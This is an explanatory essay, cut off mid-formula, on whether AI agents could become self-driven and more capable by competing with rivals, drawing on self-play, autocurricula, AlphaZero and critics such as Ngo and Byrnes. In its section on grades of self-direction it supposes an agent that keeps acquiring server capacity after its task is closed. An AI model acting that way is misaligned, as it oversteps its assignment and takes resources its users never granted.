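# Could an AI system be a self-driven agent that grows more capable by competing with rivals?

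## What "self-driven" and "growing through competition" mean

Competition is an old way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the 1990s a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself and became the first to play competitively against human experts. AlphaZero, built by the company DeepMind, later learned chess, shogi and Go the same way. Some researchers expect this method to work well beyond board games. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) proposed that agents that keep adapting to one another can generate a stream of new challenges without a designer having to invent them. Others expect agents in such contests to stop improving, or to learn skills that are useless outside the game.

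Whether competition can make an AI system more capable is a separate question from whether it makes the system self-driven, and the answers can differ. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but it does nothing between games and has never chosen a game, an opponent or a reason for playing. Conversely, a developer can make a mediocre system more independent by removing the points at which it stops to ask a user for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability, and shows how developers can vary it while the underlying model stays the same.

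### Agents, policies and rewards

In the broad sense, an agent is a system that perceives a situation, acts on it and has the results judged. A chess program fits this definition because it reads the board, moves, and wins or loses. So does a language model with access to a computer, which reads files, runs commands and either completes the job or fails. Narrower definitions vary, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard one, even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines it as one in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The paper instead rates systems by degree on five dimensions, with learning, autonomy and goal-directed behaviour rated separately.

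An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input, such as a board position or a stretch of text, into a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, for instance 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Suppose an agent goes left at a fork half the time. When it goes left and receives a reward, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that it goes left at similar forks 51 times in 100. Over millions of such adjustments the agent becomes skilled, without anyone explaining to it why one action was better than another.

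A reward is verifiable when a fixed check computes it, such as whether an answer is correct or who won a game. Games have these checks built in, which is one reason so much research on competition uses them. Such checks are scarcer outside games. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

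Two abilities matter most to the claims about rivals. Planning means choosing an action by working out what would follow from several alternatives. Strategic ability means choosing in view of what other agents know, want and will do in reply. *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) places planning before strategic ability in its account of how an artificial system might develop. The system first learns what its actions do, then learns to combine them in sequence to reach a goal. It takes account of other agents' minds only after recognising that it did not cause some of the changes around it. Reinforcement learning guarantees neither ability, because a reflex that happens to win earns the same reward as a plan that wins.

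### Three grades of "self-driven"

"Self-driven" can mean anything from working unattended to having purposes that nobody assigned. Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can read, edit and run programs) to make a slow website load faster.

At the lowest level of self-direction, an agent acts for long stretches without instruction. For example, it may spend hours working towards a user's goal by reading code, changing it, running tests, and undoing changes that fail. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, defines an autonomous agent similarly, as one that makes multi-step plans towards goals the user specifies and doesn't need approval for each step.

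Existing systems clearly reach this grade, though people disagree about how far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Citing another outlet's report on METR's November 2026 update, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results from everyday work are more modest. By OpenAI's own count, relayed in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents complete on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this sort of company data that benchmarks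 badly overstate the length of real tasks agents can handle, but even on his reading, agents do work unattended.

The test agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their abilities.

At the next grade up, the agent sets its own subgoals or practice problems. The coding agent, for example, builds a timing tool without being asked, finds that images cause most of the delay, and makes smaller images its next target. The system can also produce its own practice problems. In proposer-solver training, one model, or one role of a model, writes problems for another to solve. An agent that chooses its own subgoals and keeps pursuing them without step-by-step instruction is self-driven in the ordinary sense of the term.

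Current agents direct themselves within an assigned task but hardly at all outside one. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) rated six systems from 0 to 5 for self-direction, both when a user had engaged them and when they were idle. Three task agents, Claude Code, Manus and Hermes, each scored 3 for forming goals while at work. When idle they scored 0, 0 and 2, and everything they did came from a schedule that a user had configured. To earn the higher idle ratings, a system had to keep acting after every prompt, schedule and outside event was removed. Only a companion program called Airi passed this test. Presgraves built Airi himself and was the sole rater, so that result needs an independent check. He scored the other systems provisionally, largely from public documentation.

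Breaking down a task is also easier than judging what is worth doing. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in a separate investigation at Anthropic, METR found human researchers still in control of the work but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

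The highest grade is having ends of one's own, which are goals that a system pursues for their own sake although no designer or user set them. Suppose the website is now fast and the user has closed the task, but the agent keeps acquiring server capacity that serves no assigned job. Acquiring capacity would then be a candidate for such an end. If the agent had rented the same servers to finish the speed-up, renting them would only have been a step towards the assigned goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) draws on an older philosophical sense of autonomy, the ability to decide the goal of one's action, which fits this grade.

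Good performance cannot settle whether a system has such ends. Richard Ngo's essay series *AGI safety from first principles* separates an agent's design objective, which is whatever its makers or evolution selected it to do well at, from the goals of the agent itself. Insects sustain elaborate societies on instinct, with no grasp of what a society is. Ngo thought the same probably held for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems that learned to play video games: they could win without understanding what winning was. He lists six traits that would make a system goal-directed, each a matter of degree:

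- It understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones.
- It chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- It is sensitive to effects that are distant in space or time.
- It is unified behind the plan it judges best.
- It adapts that plan as circumstances change.

A satellite navigator that reroutes a car around traffic shows a little of the third trait. The six traits describe how a system pursues a goal, not where the goal came from, so a system could score high on all of them and still serve only its users. An agent is self-driven in the strong sense if it has these traits and also has goals of its own. No existing system clearly meets that standard, and researchers disagree about whether competition would push one towards it.

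### Three kinds of competition

A rival is another adapting agent whose success lowers the first agent's reward or its chance of being kept. A fixed maze is not a rival, however hard it is, because it doesn't adapt to the agent solving it.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have nothing to bargain over. Chess is the standard example. An AI system usually adapts through changes to its network's weights, which reinforcement learning adjusts after each batch of games.

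A mixed-motive game is an interaction in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Contests for resources are often mixed-motive. For example, each fishing boat on a lake profits from a bigger catch, but all of them lose if the fish run out. Agents can also adapt to these games through changes to their weights, but those built on language models often change written text instead. An agent may keep notes on which offers its rivals accepted, or rewrite the short program that places its bids, while the model's weights stay unchanged. A person can read the notes or the program to see what the agent has learned.

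Under selection, the trainer or the environment discards the losers and copies the winners. This changes the make-up of the population, and no individual has to learn anything. For example, suppose ten fixed programs win 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of their games against a standard set of opponents. Replacing the lower five with copies of the upper five raises the average from 50% to 75%, although no program plays better than it did before. To get past 95%, the population needs a source of variation, such as random changes to the copies, or members that also learn. Leibo and colleagues describe a method with learning members, called Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which successful groups of agents grow in number. Where resources are limited, this growth causes crowding, which undermines the strategy that made the agents successful.

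These kinds of competition can overlap. "Zero-sum" and "mixed-motive" describe how far one competitor's gain is another's loss, while "selection" describes what happens to the losers. A chess tournament that eliminates the weakest programs is therefore both zero-sum and selective.

Rivalry between AI companies is a separate case because the engineers do the adapting. It may well make AI systems more capable, but the systems themselves don't have to compete with rivals.

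### A chaser and a runner

Two agents, a chaser and a runner, share a walled yard with a thick pillar in the middle. The chaser earns 1 if it touches the runner within a minute and −1 if it does not, and the runner earns the opposite. Both begin by moving at random. The catch rates below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

In round one, the chaser learns to head straight for the runner, which wanders aimlessly, and catches it nine times in ten. The runner now has a new task, because wandering used to be safe enough but now usually gets it caught.

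In round two, the runner learns to circle the pillar, keeping it between itself and the chaser. The chaser now catches it only two times in ten. The chaser's weights haven't changed, but its task is harder because the runner now always has cover.

In round three the chaser learns to double back and meet the runner on the far side of the pillar, which raises its catch rate to eight in ten. Steady circling now usually gets the runner caught, so it will have to watch which way the chaser is going before choosing its own direction, or learn to feint.

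V(c, r) is the chaser's average reward when the chaser uses policy c and the runner uses policy r. The game is zero-sum, so the runner's average reward is −V(c, r). After round one, V is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After round two, it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, although only r has changed. Leibo and colleagues call such a shift a challenge, meaning a change in the value of one policy relative to others. An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another by changing their behaviour. Neither agent has to decide to experiment, because each keeps doing whatever brings it the most reward, and that changes as the other agent's behaviour changes.

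The example also shows why a win rate is a poor measure of progress. The chaser makes fewer catches after round three than after round one, yet it can now beat a runner that would have escaped it before. Finding out whether it has improved overall requires storing the old runners and testing it against all of them. The chaser might fail that test. If doubling back has replaced its habit of heading straight for the target, a runner that goes back to wandering aimlessly will escape, the chaser will relearn the direct approach, and the runner will return to the pillar. This is called cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one, as in rock-paper-scissors, so overall skill does not rise.

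Self-play is training in which a system's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. One network could play both parts in the yard, with a signal at the start of each game indicating which one to play. Leibo and colleagues explain that self-play is attractive because it provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. They add that successful versions of the method also train against a large and varied stock of old policies, so that the system doesn't forget how to beat them. The "self" in self-play refers only to the opponent. Researchers still build the yard, write the reward and start every game, so a system can train by self-play for years without being self-driven in any grade.

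Transfer is improvement on tasks that were not part of training. The chaser's skill has transferred if its games against the runner make it better at chasing in a yard with two pillars, or at intercepting a rolling ball. It would take much broader transfer for those games to help it plan a delivery route or negotiate a price.

### Ability gained and ability revealed

A tournament between finished models does not train them. If two language models with fixed weights play a thousand hands of poker, the results may rank them correctly, but any skill the results reflect was there before the first hand.

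Such a contest can still change something in two ways. A language model can adjust during a match because it reads the record of earlier hands before each decision, and the adjustment lasts as long as that record stays in the text it reads. Developers can also act on the result by keeping the winner or training the next model on the games, which makes the tournament a round of selection or training. In each case, the important question is what persists after the match, such as different weights, a rewritten strategy, or a changed population.

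Even a lasting gain may come from practice alone rather than from rivalry. If a chaser improves over a million games against a runner that adapts, one would need a comparison to tell whether the runner's adapting helped. One would train a second chaser for just as long against a runner that never changes, and then test both chasers on opponents that neither has met.

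## The case that competition with rivals builds general ability

Leibo and colleagues argue that rivals help an agent learn, and they start with an imagined solitary game on the 19-by-19 grid used for Go. The player places black stones and tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to run the stones along the edge. A learner can find this by trial and error, and then it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's expansion and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

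Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a wide range of complex environments. By that definition, the environments a lone learner encounters limit its ability. Researchers can raise that limit by building more environments, and they have made 3D worlds in which agents learn to navigate mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests borrowed from psychology. But building these worlds is slow, much like designing video games, and an agent eventually learns all it can from each one. Engineers therefore cannot produce interesting environments fast enough, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

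An autocurriculum would avoid this bottleneck, since the new tasks come from the rivals. Leibo and colleagues think life on Earth solved its own "problem problem" this way. For instance, early photosynthesisers released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which created a new environment for everything that evolved later.

A player facing a new strategy also has to learn what to do in reply and how to do it. A tennis player whose opponent starts rushing the net has to realise that a lob would work and then learn to hit one.

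Competition could also solve an old problem in reinforcement learning. The method can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows occasionally, and complex, useful behaviour almost never appears by chance. The usual remedies are to make the agent try actions it currently rates as worse, or to give it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent among rivals may need neither, because it reaches new behaviour just by pursuing the most reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

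### An opponent of about equal skill

An agent learns little from new tasks that are far too hard or too easy. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) call self-play a "perfect curriculum" because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

Simple arithmetic shows why an even match helps. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0. An agent learns by comparing games that went well with games that went badly, so it needs some of each. If it wins with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the players are even, about 0.01 when the agent wins one game in a hundred, and zero when it always loses. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues make the same point in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) about training a program to beat a grandmaster. A beginner trained directly on that goal would never win, so it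 would never receive a reward to learn from.

Equal skill is not always enough, though. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle and to take and save penalty kicks. Two beginners who cannot stand up are evenly matched, but neither is likely to score even by accident. The researchers therefore rewarded basics such as standing and moving forward during roughly the first 10–15% of training, and phased those rewards out. They also had to pair agents with randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, because when agents trained only against the latest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. With this help, the agents learned to tackle, duck and fool opponents, although no reward was specifically for those skills.

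How much players learn from competing also depends on the game. Two evenly matched players of noughts and crosses soon draw every game, and then neither has anything to learn from the other. Go is better suited to this kind of learning because its simple rules allow an enormous number of strategies. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large populations of agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", and compares rich game worlds to jungles and poor ones to deserts.

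### Which pressure should produce which ability

The claim that rivalry builds "general ability" is easier to test when broken down into particular pressures and the abilities they should reward.

An opponent that learns will exploit habits, which should reward varied play. Suppose a goalkeeper saves every penalty when he dives to the correct side, and a kicker shoots left 70% of the time. A goalkeeper who notices will always dive left, and the kicker will score only 30% of the time. If the kicker instead shoots left and right equally often, he will score half the time whatever the goalkeeper does. A goalkeeper who dived at random would not have given him a reason to change. Varied play is the most modest ability on the list, since a coin toss can produce it.

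An agent should learn to plan when its actions have delayed consequences. In chess, taking a pawn now may lose the game 20 moves later, but a beginner will often fail to punish the mistake. As the opponent improves, an agent that looks three moves ahead starts losing to one that looks five ahead. Leibo and colleagues point to AlphaZero's habit of giving up pieces for a better position, which surprised human players and has influenced professional chess. A long maze also delays reward without a rival, but a rival can keep raising the amount of foresight needed. Even then, an agent may succeed by recognizing promising positions instead of working out what follows from each move.

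When players hide information from one another, it helps to model what the others know. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf side and the rest try to identify them through discussion. A werewolf who speaks too confidently about someone's role reveals knowledge that a villager could not have, so it has to keep track of what a villager would know. *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which language models played Werewolf and showed camouflage, trust, confrontation and leadership. This is weak evidence that competition taught them these skills, because language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deception, before they play.

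Malthusian reinforcement learning is built on the idea that scarce resources and growing populations should push agents into new niches. Its agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one policy network. The agents are spread over many copies of a game, called islands. When a species earns more reward on one island than on others, more of its members go there in later episodes. The share of a species sent to island i is μ(i) = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ), and training raises wᵢ when the species does relatively well there. The total number of agents stays fixed, so a population grows on one island only by shrinking elsewhere.

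Leibo, Perolat and colleagues tested the method in a game called Clamity. Each agent is a young clam that can swim until it settles. It then grows a shell and earns food in proportion to the shell's size. Shells that touch another clam's shell earn nothing. Rich feeding patches lie out of sight, more than ten steps from the start. An episode lasts 250 steps, so a clam that settles sooner has more time to feed. A clam trained alone learns to settle at once and never discovers the patches. In a crowd, clams that settle at once touch other shells and go hungry, so they learn to spread out, and some reach the patches.

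The researchers then tested each trained policy on its own. Policies trained in changing crowds swam to the patches and settled there. A policy trained alone with the same settings never did, and a version with a curiosity bonus found the patches only occasionally. Training in fixed groups of 32 also worked, but less consistently, and performance eventually declined. This is close to the comparison needed in the case of the two chasers, because it compares learners trained with rivals to learners trained without them. However, the designers chose a game in which crowding pushes agents towards the reward. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often other environments would have this property.

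A second game, Allelopathy, shows niches more directly. Agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth. An agent's reward rises with each successive shrub of the same type, up to a maximum, and drops back to the lowest level when it switches. Agents therefore do better by specialising, and specialists in one type benefit from having specialists in the other nearby. Groups drawn from four species, each with its own network, earned more than groups from a single species. Both groups had changing populations, so the difference came from the separate networks, which were free to specialise.

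Shifting alliances should reward negotiation. Suppose three agents divide 10 points by majority vote. A and B agree to take 5 each, so C offers B 6 and keeps 4. A now has nothing and can offer C 5. Whatever split two agents agree on, the third can offer one of them more. An agent's score then depends on proposing deals that others will accept and judging which partners will stick to them.

Negotiation also matters where agents share a resource. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which some agents learned to punish others that took too much from a common pool. Punishing puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so each agent would prefer to leave it to someone else, which gives the group a new problem to solve. They think trying to cooperate can produce a sequence of harder tasks, just as competition can.

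### Ngo's two stages of training

In his 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo explains how competition between agents might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of people. He imagines agents competing for virtual food in a large simulated world. Skill at eating virtual food has no direct use, but to gather more of it, the agents might work out the world's physics, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. Researchers would care far more about those skills, but would find them much harder to reward directly. A simple reward that makes the agents compete could produce them indirectly.

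Ngo divides the training into two stages, modelled on human evolution. Over a very long period, evolution gave people general skills such as abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds. It selected for almost none of today's jobs, yet people can learn them in a few years. An AI system might likewise spend most of its training among rivals and then need only a little more training to do useful work. Ngo worries about the motives the first stage might instil, but that is separate from whether it would build ability.

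He expects the two stages to fit most ways of training AGI, including training a single agent without rivals, where a complex environment could supply the challenges. In 2020, he thought the system closest to this picture was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text. He also noted that agents had mastered Go and the strategy game StarCraft without seeming to acquire very general skills, which he took as evidence that designing the right training would be hard.

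### The precedents: TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program, showed early on how far self-play could take a learner. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, its network estimates the likely result from any position, and the program plays the move with the best estimate. The same network chooses the moves for both sides. If it gives White a 60% chance of winning and only 50% one move later, training lowers the earlier estimate. The actual result corrects the last estimate of the game. At move t, the weights change by

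α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs from the first move to move t. Yₖ is the estimate at move k, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise it. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, while λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it reaches back to earlier positions.

Tesauro's backgammon network, TD-Gammon, started from random play and a plain description of the board. After training on 200,000 games, it reached a strong intermediate level, matching his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games. Later versions were much better, and version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts also changed how they play several opening rolls because of TD-Gammon's analysis.

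Some of TD-Gammon's strength came from human design rather than self-play. The stronger versions used input features that Tesauro had designed by hand to capture expert concepts. He also wrote the short lookahead search used by later versions, and the program used a formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, thought the program judged unclear positions far better than he did, but that people could often beat it in positions where they could calculate the answer. TD-Gammon is therefore a better precedent for learning judgement than for learning to plan.

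The dice in backgammon also helped. Tesauro notes that they expose the program to varied positions and help ensure that even random games eventually end, which gives the program a result to learn from. In games without dice, such as checkers and Go, researchers had found that a program trained by self-play could settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself.

Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a backgammon player without reinforcement learning. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero and improved it by hill-climbing, trying small changes and keeping those that did well in play. This crude method produced a competitive player, which suggests that Tesauro's learning rule was not essential. It remains unclear how much of the improvement came from competition and how much from features of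 backgammon itself.

AlphaZero is the stronger precedent for planning, because it looks ahead before every move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v. A search procedure uses these to explore promising continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training. The search produces improved move probabilities, π, and the finished game produces a result, z. Training then reduces (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. In effect, the network learns to predict results and to pick, without searching, the moves that the search would choose.

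After training for nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go, so these results show a general training method rather than a single system with general ability.

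Engineers wrote the search algorithm that AlphaZero used to look ahead, so it did not learn this skill from self-play. They also gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to recognise when a game was over, and they arranged the network's inputs and outputs to match the board. Self-play taught AlphaZero which moves to consider and how to judge the resulting positions.

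*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that kept the same style of search but learned its own model of how a game unfolds. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games and set records on Atari video games. The Atari games had no adapting opponent, so a system can learn a model for planning without competing against a rival.

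### The argument as premises

The conclusion is that competing with rivals can build general ability, which does not rule out other methods. Premises 1 and 3 follow largely from the definitions of a fixed environment and a rival, and the other premises are empirical.

1. A learner in a fixed environment has nothing further to gain once it has found the best policy there.
2. **Empirical:** People cannot design enough varied environments by hand to produce general ability.
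3. When a rival changes its strategy, the learner's best reply can change, which creates a new task without a designer.
4. **Empirical:** Rivals of similar skill keep these tasks at a difficulty from which the learner can improve.
5. **Empirical:** In a rich enough environment, the tasks keep getting harder and do not merely repeat. Leibo and colleagues themselves doubt that this happens automatically.
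6. **Empirical:** Learners meet these tasks by acquiring abilities such as planning, modelling others and negotiating, and not just a collection of tricks for one game.
7. **Empirical:** Those abilities carry over to useful work after a relatively small amount of further training.
8. Therefore, long training among rivals in a rich environment, followed by brief training on useful work, can produce a system with general ability.

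## The case that competition is neither sufficient nor necessary

Critics say that training against rivals is not enough, because the agents become very good at their game but gain no broader capabilities. This objection targets premises 5 to 7. A separate objection is that AI systems can become broadly capable without rivals. This doesn't refute the conclusion, which claims only that competition can work. But if it is right, premise 2 is in doubt, and there is much less reason to build elaborate worlds of competing agents.

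### The game sets the ceiling

Ngo, whose two-stage picture of training favours competition, also gives one of the main reasons to doubt it. He contrasts two views of the environments in which AI systems learn. On the "easy paths hypothesis", many environments would lead a learner to general intelligence. On the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, and in most environments a learner picks up only narrow skills.

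The "path" is the series of changes that training makes to a network's weights. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a landscape, with height showing how badly the network does at its task, training moves the network downhill in small steps. A general reasoner might sit at the lowest point, but training could still miss it if all the nearby slopes lead to a shallower valley of useful tricks. So even if general intelligence would win the game, training can reach it only if each small step towards it also improves the score.

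Ngo draws his evidence from the history of AI. Chess, Go and StarCraft required less general intelligence than researchers had expected, and training on such games produced agents whose skills were useful only in the game. He thinks this happened because training rewards a network only for its performance on the task at hand, not for using methods that also work elsewhere. These games are competitive, and AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play, so this history is direct evidence against the idea that a strong rival is enough. It is weaker evidence against the idea that competition among many agents in a richer world is enough, and Ngo himself lists autocurricula among the features that might turn a hard path into an easy one.

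Humans seem to be a counterexample, since nobody designed their ancestral environment to produce mathematicians. Ngo answers that only intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find that their own environment produced intelligence, however rare such environments are. He also imagines giving every animal species as many neurons as a human, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years while their bodies stay the same. He expects most species would get better at their existing way of life and never do advanced mathematics. This is a guess, and he says he is very uncertain about the whole hypothesis.

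Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that environments were not the bottleneck. A lack of good simulators had not held back work on Go. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that was very hard for learning programs, was freely available. OpenAI's Universe project offered agents a huge supply of games and websites and still failed. GPT-3's training ended before one full pass through its text. Gwern thought few researchers would name a shortage of unsolved tasks as their main problem.

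Ngo accepted that the claim was weak as a description of 2020, but said he was mostly thinking about the coming decades. He asked what researchers would do if they had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. He argued that if they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, environments will eventually become the bottleneck. He also agreed that GPT-3 was some evidence that the environment matters less than he had thought.

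Gwern's reply also poses a problem for supporters of competition. If researchers already have more tasks than their systems can solve, an autocurriculum's endless supply of new ones is of little use yet.

### Contests narrow as the players improve

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection, that arms races alone produce only limited innovation. One of its co-authors, Leibo, had helped to propose autocurricula. In a two-player zero-sum game, the paper argues, the range of workable strategies shrinks as skill rises, until play cycles among the few that remain. Two experts therefore keep meeting the same strategies, and each has less and less that is new to learn from.

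What they want instead is "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates new situations to learn from, and further discoveries build on those. They think this is possible only outside two-player zero-sum games, and that it needs several social processes at once, because each one stalls by itself:

- **Crowding** pushes agents to look for unused resources, but often leaves them unable to reach arrangements that require cooperation.
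- **Lasting relationships** make it worthwhile to return favours, which makes it worthwhile to cheat, then to detect cheats, then to evade detection. A group can still get stuck in a collective habit that no member can profitably leave.
- **Imitation** spreads good ideas. But when inventing is costly and copying is cheap, too many agents copy, and soon there is little new to copy.
- **Language and culture** let a group store what its members learn and pass it on, so that each generation starts further ahead.

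Cooperation also carries a risk, because in biology, individuals that merge into a tightly coordinated whole tend to become simpler. Social insects with specialised castes, for example, have smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think human culture avoided this because people move between overlapping groups and never fused into a single organism.

This is a proposal, and nobody has shown that combining all four processes would succeed. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that existing multi-agent methods still fail to produce compounding innovation. A narrowing contest can still produce a very high level of skill, as it did for AlphaZero in chess. The objection to such a contest is that learning eventually stops and the resulting skill is limited to one game.

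### Endless new tasks can still be the wrong tasks

Even a contest that never narrowed and kept giving agents new problems forever might not make them more generally capable. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) imagine a process that trains an agent on an endless series of mazes while steadily enlarging its memory. The process would score well on most measures of novelty, but the agent would only ever be good at mazes. Likewise, they note, an agent that can do anything in the video game Minecraft shouldn't be trusted to drive a car.

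They call system A more general than system B on a set of tasks if A performs acceptably on more of them and does at least as well as B on every task B can handle. For a system to keep becoming more general, they argue, something has to keep finding suitable new training data for it. A simulator with a fixed set of adjustable features can't supply such data indefinitely, however many combinations it allows. A system also can't rely on learning from whatever it happens to encounter. For example, a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon visits Amazon more, learns to use it better, gets better results there, and eventually stops looking anywhere else.

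Their answer is to choose each new task m by maximising

C(m, π) + α Σᵢ D(m, mᵢ) − Σₖ βₖ G(m, gₖ)

Here C is how much the current policy π could learn from the task. D measures how different the task is from each task mᵢ already found, and G measures how far it is from each example task gₖ that people care about. The weights α and βₖ set how much variety and usefulness count.

Competition can supply part of this. Jiang and colleagues discuss one method, a game in which a teacher designs environments and a student tries to solve them. In the zero-sum version, the teacher's reward is the student's regret, which is the best possible score minus the student's score. If the best possible score in a maze is 10 and the student gets 4, the teacher gets 6. A maze with no exit gives the teacher no reward, because no student could have done better. The teacher therefore looks for solvable tasks that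 the student has not yet solved.

That takes care of C, and it may produce variety. But it does not keep the tasks close to anything useful, because regret is just as large in a pointless maze as in a valuable one. Premises 4 and 5 of the argument for competition could therefore both hold while premise 7 fails. Jiang and colleagues suggest the internet as a better training ground than any game, since it keeps growing and is full of tasks that people want done, but they leave open how to build a system that explores it this way.

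### Whether developers need to repeat evolution

The objections so far are that competition would not be enough. Critics also argue that developers don't need it, and Steven Byrnes makes one version of this argument by disputing the comparison with evolution. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, which engineers wrote, adjusts the weights of an inner algorithm, which is the trained player. People who compare AI training to evolution expect the outer algorithm to do most of the design work, until it produces an inner algorithm that can learn and reason by itself in ways its makers don't understand.

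Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the engineers' source code and a human lifetime corresponds to a training run. Evolution has no counterpart, because engineers design the algorithm. He points out that people who wanted to build flapping-wing aircraft studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of machines. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

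He also argues that the search would take too long. Evolution tests a brain design by letting the animal grow up and live. A search for new learning algorithms would likewise have to run each candidate long enough for it to learn about the world, which Byrnes guesses would take at least weeks or months. At three months a run, ten years of testing candidates one after another would yield 40 results. That may be enough to tune a few settings in an existing design, but it is far too little information to design a mind from scratch. An algorithm found this way would probably also run slowly. For instance, a network that has to learn its own way of sorting a list must build it out of matrix multiplications, while a programmer would use the fast sorting methods that computers already have.

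A commenter objected that Byrnes had ignored self-play and evolving populations of agents, such as the league of players that trained AlphaStar. Byrnes replied that automated searches are useful but contribute little of the design. He calculated that in one published search for a learning rule, the automated part supplied at most 104 bits of information, on top of probably thousands of lines of code written by people.

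Byrnes's argument works against the idea that competition has to rediscover how to learn. It doesn't rule out the more modest claim that a learner designed by people would benefit from training against rivals, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes wasn't defending language models either, since he doubted that successors to GPT-3 would reach AGI.

### Language models as a counterexample

Language models are now the main evidence that general ability doesn't require rivals, because neither stage of their training needs an opponent. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, then apply reinforcement learning to problems with verifiable rewards.

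The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025, for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, by giving a model already trained on text a set of problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Fixed rules checked whether each answer was correct and whether the reasoning followed the requested format. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of reasoning and began to recheck its own steps. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

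One part of the method looks a little like a contest. The model answers each problem several times, and the credit for an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

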